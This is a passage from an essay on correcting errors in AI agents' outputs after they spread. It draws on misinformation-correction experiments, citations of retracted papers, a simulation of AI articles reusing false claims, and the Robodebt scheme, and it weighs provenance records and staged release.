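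When Simmons measured the two separately, corrections moved beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 of the misinformation's effect remained. He warns against relying on either number because the studies differ so much and some may be flawed. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) agree that corrections have an effect but estimate it at 0.39 standard deviations. They defend their combined measure as a test of whether the correction or the misinformation has the stronger effect. By both sides' figures, a correction compensates for the false claim but doesn't fully undo it.

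A withdrawn statement doesn't always keep influencing people. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John and in some cases learned that a damaging one was false. The experiments found only mixed evidence that the withdrawn statement still affected their impression of him.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when they came after a delay, when people had seen the false claim several times, or when the claim had come from a credible source. An error in a trusted agent's weekly report could easily meet all three conditions.

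The other evidence on timing concerns warnings about the source. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read a news report about dead fish in a river. One named reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Some participants were told before reading each reporter's statement whether that reporter was a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Others were told only after they had answered questions about the statement. When participants judged the company's guilt 45 minutes later, the reporters' reliability affected only the judgments of those who had known about it before reading.

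This suggests that a label such as "unreviewed forecast by an AI agent" belongs at the top of the page. A message the next day saying the forecast came from an unreliable source might have little effect. Every group in the experiment read the accusation, so the results don't show how much influence it kept overall.

All these experiments measure beliefs. The warehouse manager might accept the correction completely, and she would still have four packers on the payroll.

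### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Scientific publishing has an unusually formal recall system. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and normally marks the paper itself. Authors also cite their sources by name, so researchers can count how often people continue to use retracted work.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined papers on short strands of RNA that might indicate disease. Of 792 retracted papers with any citations, 621 (78%) were cited at least once after the retraction, for a total of 6,327 later citations. The retraction notices therefore didn't stop people from using the papers. They may still have reduced citations, even though 238 papers were cited more after retraction than before it, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect earlier citations.

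Some authors cite a retracted paper to criticise it, but this seems to be rare. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited retracted papers in 2015 and early 2016. The vast majority cited them positively, although the publisher's site clearly marked the papers as retracted. The researchers selected retracted papers with more than ten recent citations, so their sample favoured work that people were still using. According to *Continued use of retracted papers*, authors rarely cite any paper negatively, so a positive citation is weaker evidence that they had checked the retracted work and still trusted it.

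Language models also miss most retractions unless they look them up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All the papers had received a lot of public attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

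Thelwall's comparison set of 34,070 supposedly valid papers accidentally included three retracted ones, whose titles began with "RETRACTED". Given the full text, the models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine cases. Three papers are very few, but the contrast is plausible, because a notice attached to a document reaches every reader of that copy, while one published elsewhere only helps readers who have learned of it and connect it to the document.

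### When AI articles become sources for other AI articles

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated a small online community in which language models repeatedly wrote short articles from conflicting reports. Each article drew on twelve items. Six always gave a false version of some fact, such as where NASA held a briefing, and two gave the correct version. Another two were either articles from the previous round or fresh reports from outside. After five rounds, a language model checked the last 96 articles in each condition.

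| The article … | Fresh outside reports | Earlier AI articles reused |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Reusing AI articles slightly increased the number of articles that repeated the false claim, and six of the seven additional articles came from one of the four models. Fewer articles endorsed the claim. The models tended to turn an assertion into a report of what others were saying, which sounds more careful but still gives the next writer every detail of the claim. When a second model checked the articles, the counts were lower but both trends remained.

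Liu then tried cleaning up the sources by replacing the false detail in 28 of 60 earlier articles with a vague phrase, such as "in one location" instead of "in Houston". Two models wrote new articles from these sources. The change made almost no difference for the twelve main facts. In one of the two samples, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, with or without the change. In a separate case involving a false quotation, the change stopped one of the models from repeating the quotation.

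The false version was still in six of the other items, so it isn't surprising that the claim came back. The experiment resembles a case where the owner corrects her forecast and one report based on it while other copies remain in use. It doesn't show what would happen if she found and corrected every copy.

Readers may not learn to distrust an unreliable assistant on their own either. In the second experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 psychology students had a series of conversations with an AI assistant that was usually helpful, usually unhelpful or mixed. Nobody told them afterwards whether it had been right, and by the end all three versions were highly persuasive. In the first experiment, where the students received feedback after every conversation, the assistant's record affected how persuasive it was. Correction notices may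 therefore also help by giving a manager a reason to treat the next forecast with more caution.

### Robodebt

The Australian government tried to reverse the effects that a faulty calculation in its Robodebt scheme had on hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme used a simple automated rule, not a language model. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency divided people's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.

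Under the scheme, someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and went on benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight. The agency would conclude that she had hidden earnings while on benefits and demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Many people paid. In other cases the agency deducted money from later benefits, sent debt collectors or took people's tax refunds.

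In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such averages was unlawful. Correcting the calculation was simple, since the agency could stop averaging and cancel the debts. When he approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded that money and dropped the remaining claims.

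On top of the refunds, the government agreed to pay 112 million dollars under the first settlement and, in September 2025, a further 475 million in compensation. Together, these payments come to about 78 cents for every dollar it had collected. The total is an imperfect measure of the cost of delay, because the second sum followed new evidence about what officials had known. Still, withdrawing a demand the day after it went out would have cost little more than sending another letter.

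Repayment could not undo some of the effects. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. The agency's database recorded how much each person owed or had paid, but not what people had gone through to find the money.

The government also knew the name of everyone who had received a demand, an advantage that few owners of an agent's outputs have.

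### Finding the readers again

Food companies face a similar problem when they recall a product. European law requires each business to record whom it bought from and whom it sold to. Each business passes the recall on to its own customers, so no one needs a record of the whole supply chain. Batch numbers stay with the goods, so a shopkeeper can tell which items to remove.

Agents' outputs could have provenance records like the source references that *Always-On Agents* proposes for agents' memories. Each forecast would carry a permanent label and version number, and any program or agent that used it would record the label with its own output. In the earlier example, a forecast reached 120 people, but the correction reached only 24 because each reader had an even chance of passing it on. If that chance were 90%, the correction would reach about 92 people, still missing almost a quarter of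 the readers.

Provenance records work best for software. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, so that no program can use a prediction without declaring it. They also describe a tool that uses engineers' annotations of their data sources to trace every consumer. Neither method helps trace an output that a person remembers, such as a number a manager heard in a meeting.

A list of recipients is simpler, but it covers only the people who received the output directly. It would contain three of the 120 readers, and those three would have to remember whom they told. The list would still be worth keeping if most readers never pass anything on.

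A Friday expiry date on a forecast can stop someone from finding the file a year later, but it doesn't help if a manager has already hired packers based on the forecast by Tuesday. In Liu's simulation, models lost access to each article after two rounds, but its claims persisted because new articles repeated them.

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted for its settings files, would here mean first showing the forecast to a few people who agree not to pass it on. If three reviewers hold it for four days and then find the error, the owner has to tell three people instead of 120, though she saves nothing if the error surfaces on the first day. Since the wait also delays correct forecasts, a company could reasonably reserve staged release for outputs that lead to expensive decisions, such as hiring.

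Hey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a withdrawn explanation had less influence if the correction offered another, though it often still had some. A correction notice that reads "Expect 100 orders a week, not 600, because the prices were wrong" is therefore probably better than "please disregard Monday's forecast". The notice could also ask readers to check any hiring or purchases they based on the figure, since only they know what those were.

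### People made the same mistakes before agents

One could object that organisations have always worked like this. Human analysts write wrong forecasts, managers hire too many people because of them, and companies survive. Robodebt happened without AI, and many scientists cited retracted papers before language models existed. On this view, semantic coupling is a drawback of using any information, and it would be unfair to count it against agents in particular.

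The reply is right about the kind of problem, but the quantities may differ. Suppose an analyst writes five reports a week and 4% are wrong, while an agent writes 500 a week and 1% are wrong. The agent has a quarter of the analyst's error rate, yet it produces five wrong reports a week, while the analyst produces one every five weeks. If it takes a day to find and inform everyone who used a wrong report, correcting the agent's errors is a full-time job. But volume by itself doesn't make the cost superadditive. The average correction time per report is still a quarter of the analyst's, and the company may have good uses for the other 495 reports.

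An error spreads further before somebody notices it when readers pass it on faster. The number of times they can pass it on is roughly the time to discovery divided by the time each step takes. If people read a forecast one day and pass it on the next, an error that stays hidden for four days gets through four steps. If agents read and reuse one another's outputs every hour, the same four days allow 96 steps, enough to reach every agent with access many times over. Agents would have to find errors about 24 times faster to limit them to four steps.

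Robodebt illustrates what can happen when automation removes a human bottleneck. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies by hand, and automation reportedly raised the number of interventions from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. People who received wrong demands complained from early on, but the scheme ran for years before the government conceded the error.

Agents could also make the problem easier to manage, because the owner could use a log of what each one read to list the decisions to check. If the warehouse manager were an agent, its decision to hire would be on that list. The owner has no such list for a human manager, who may not remember why she thought the shop needed four more packers.
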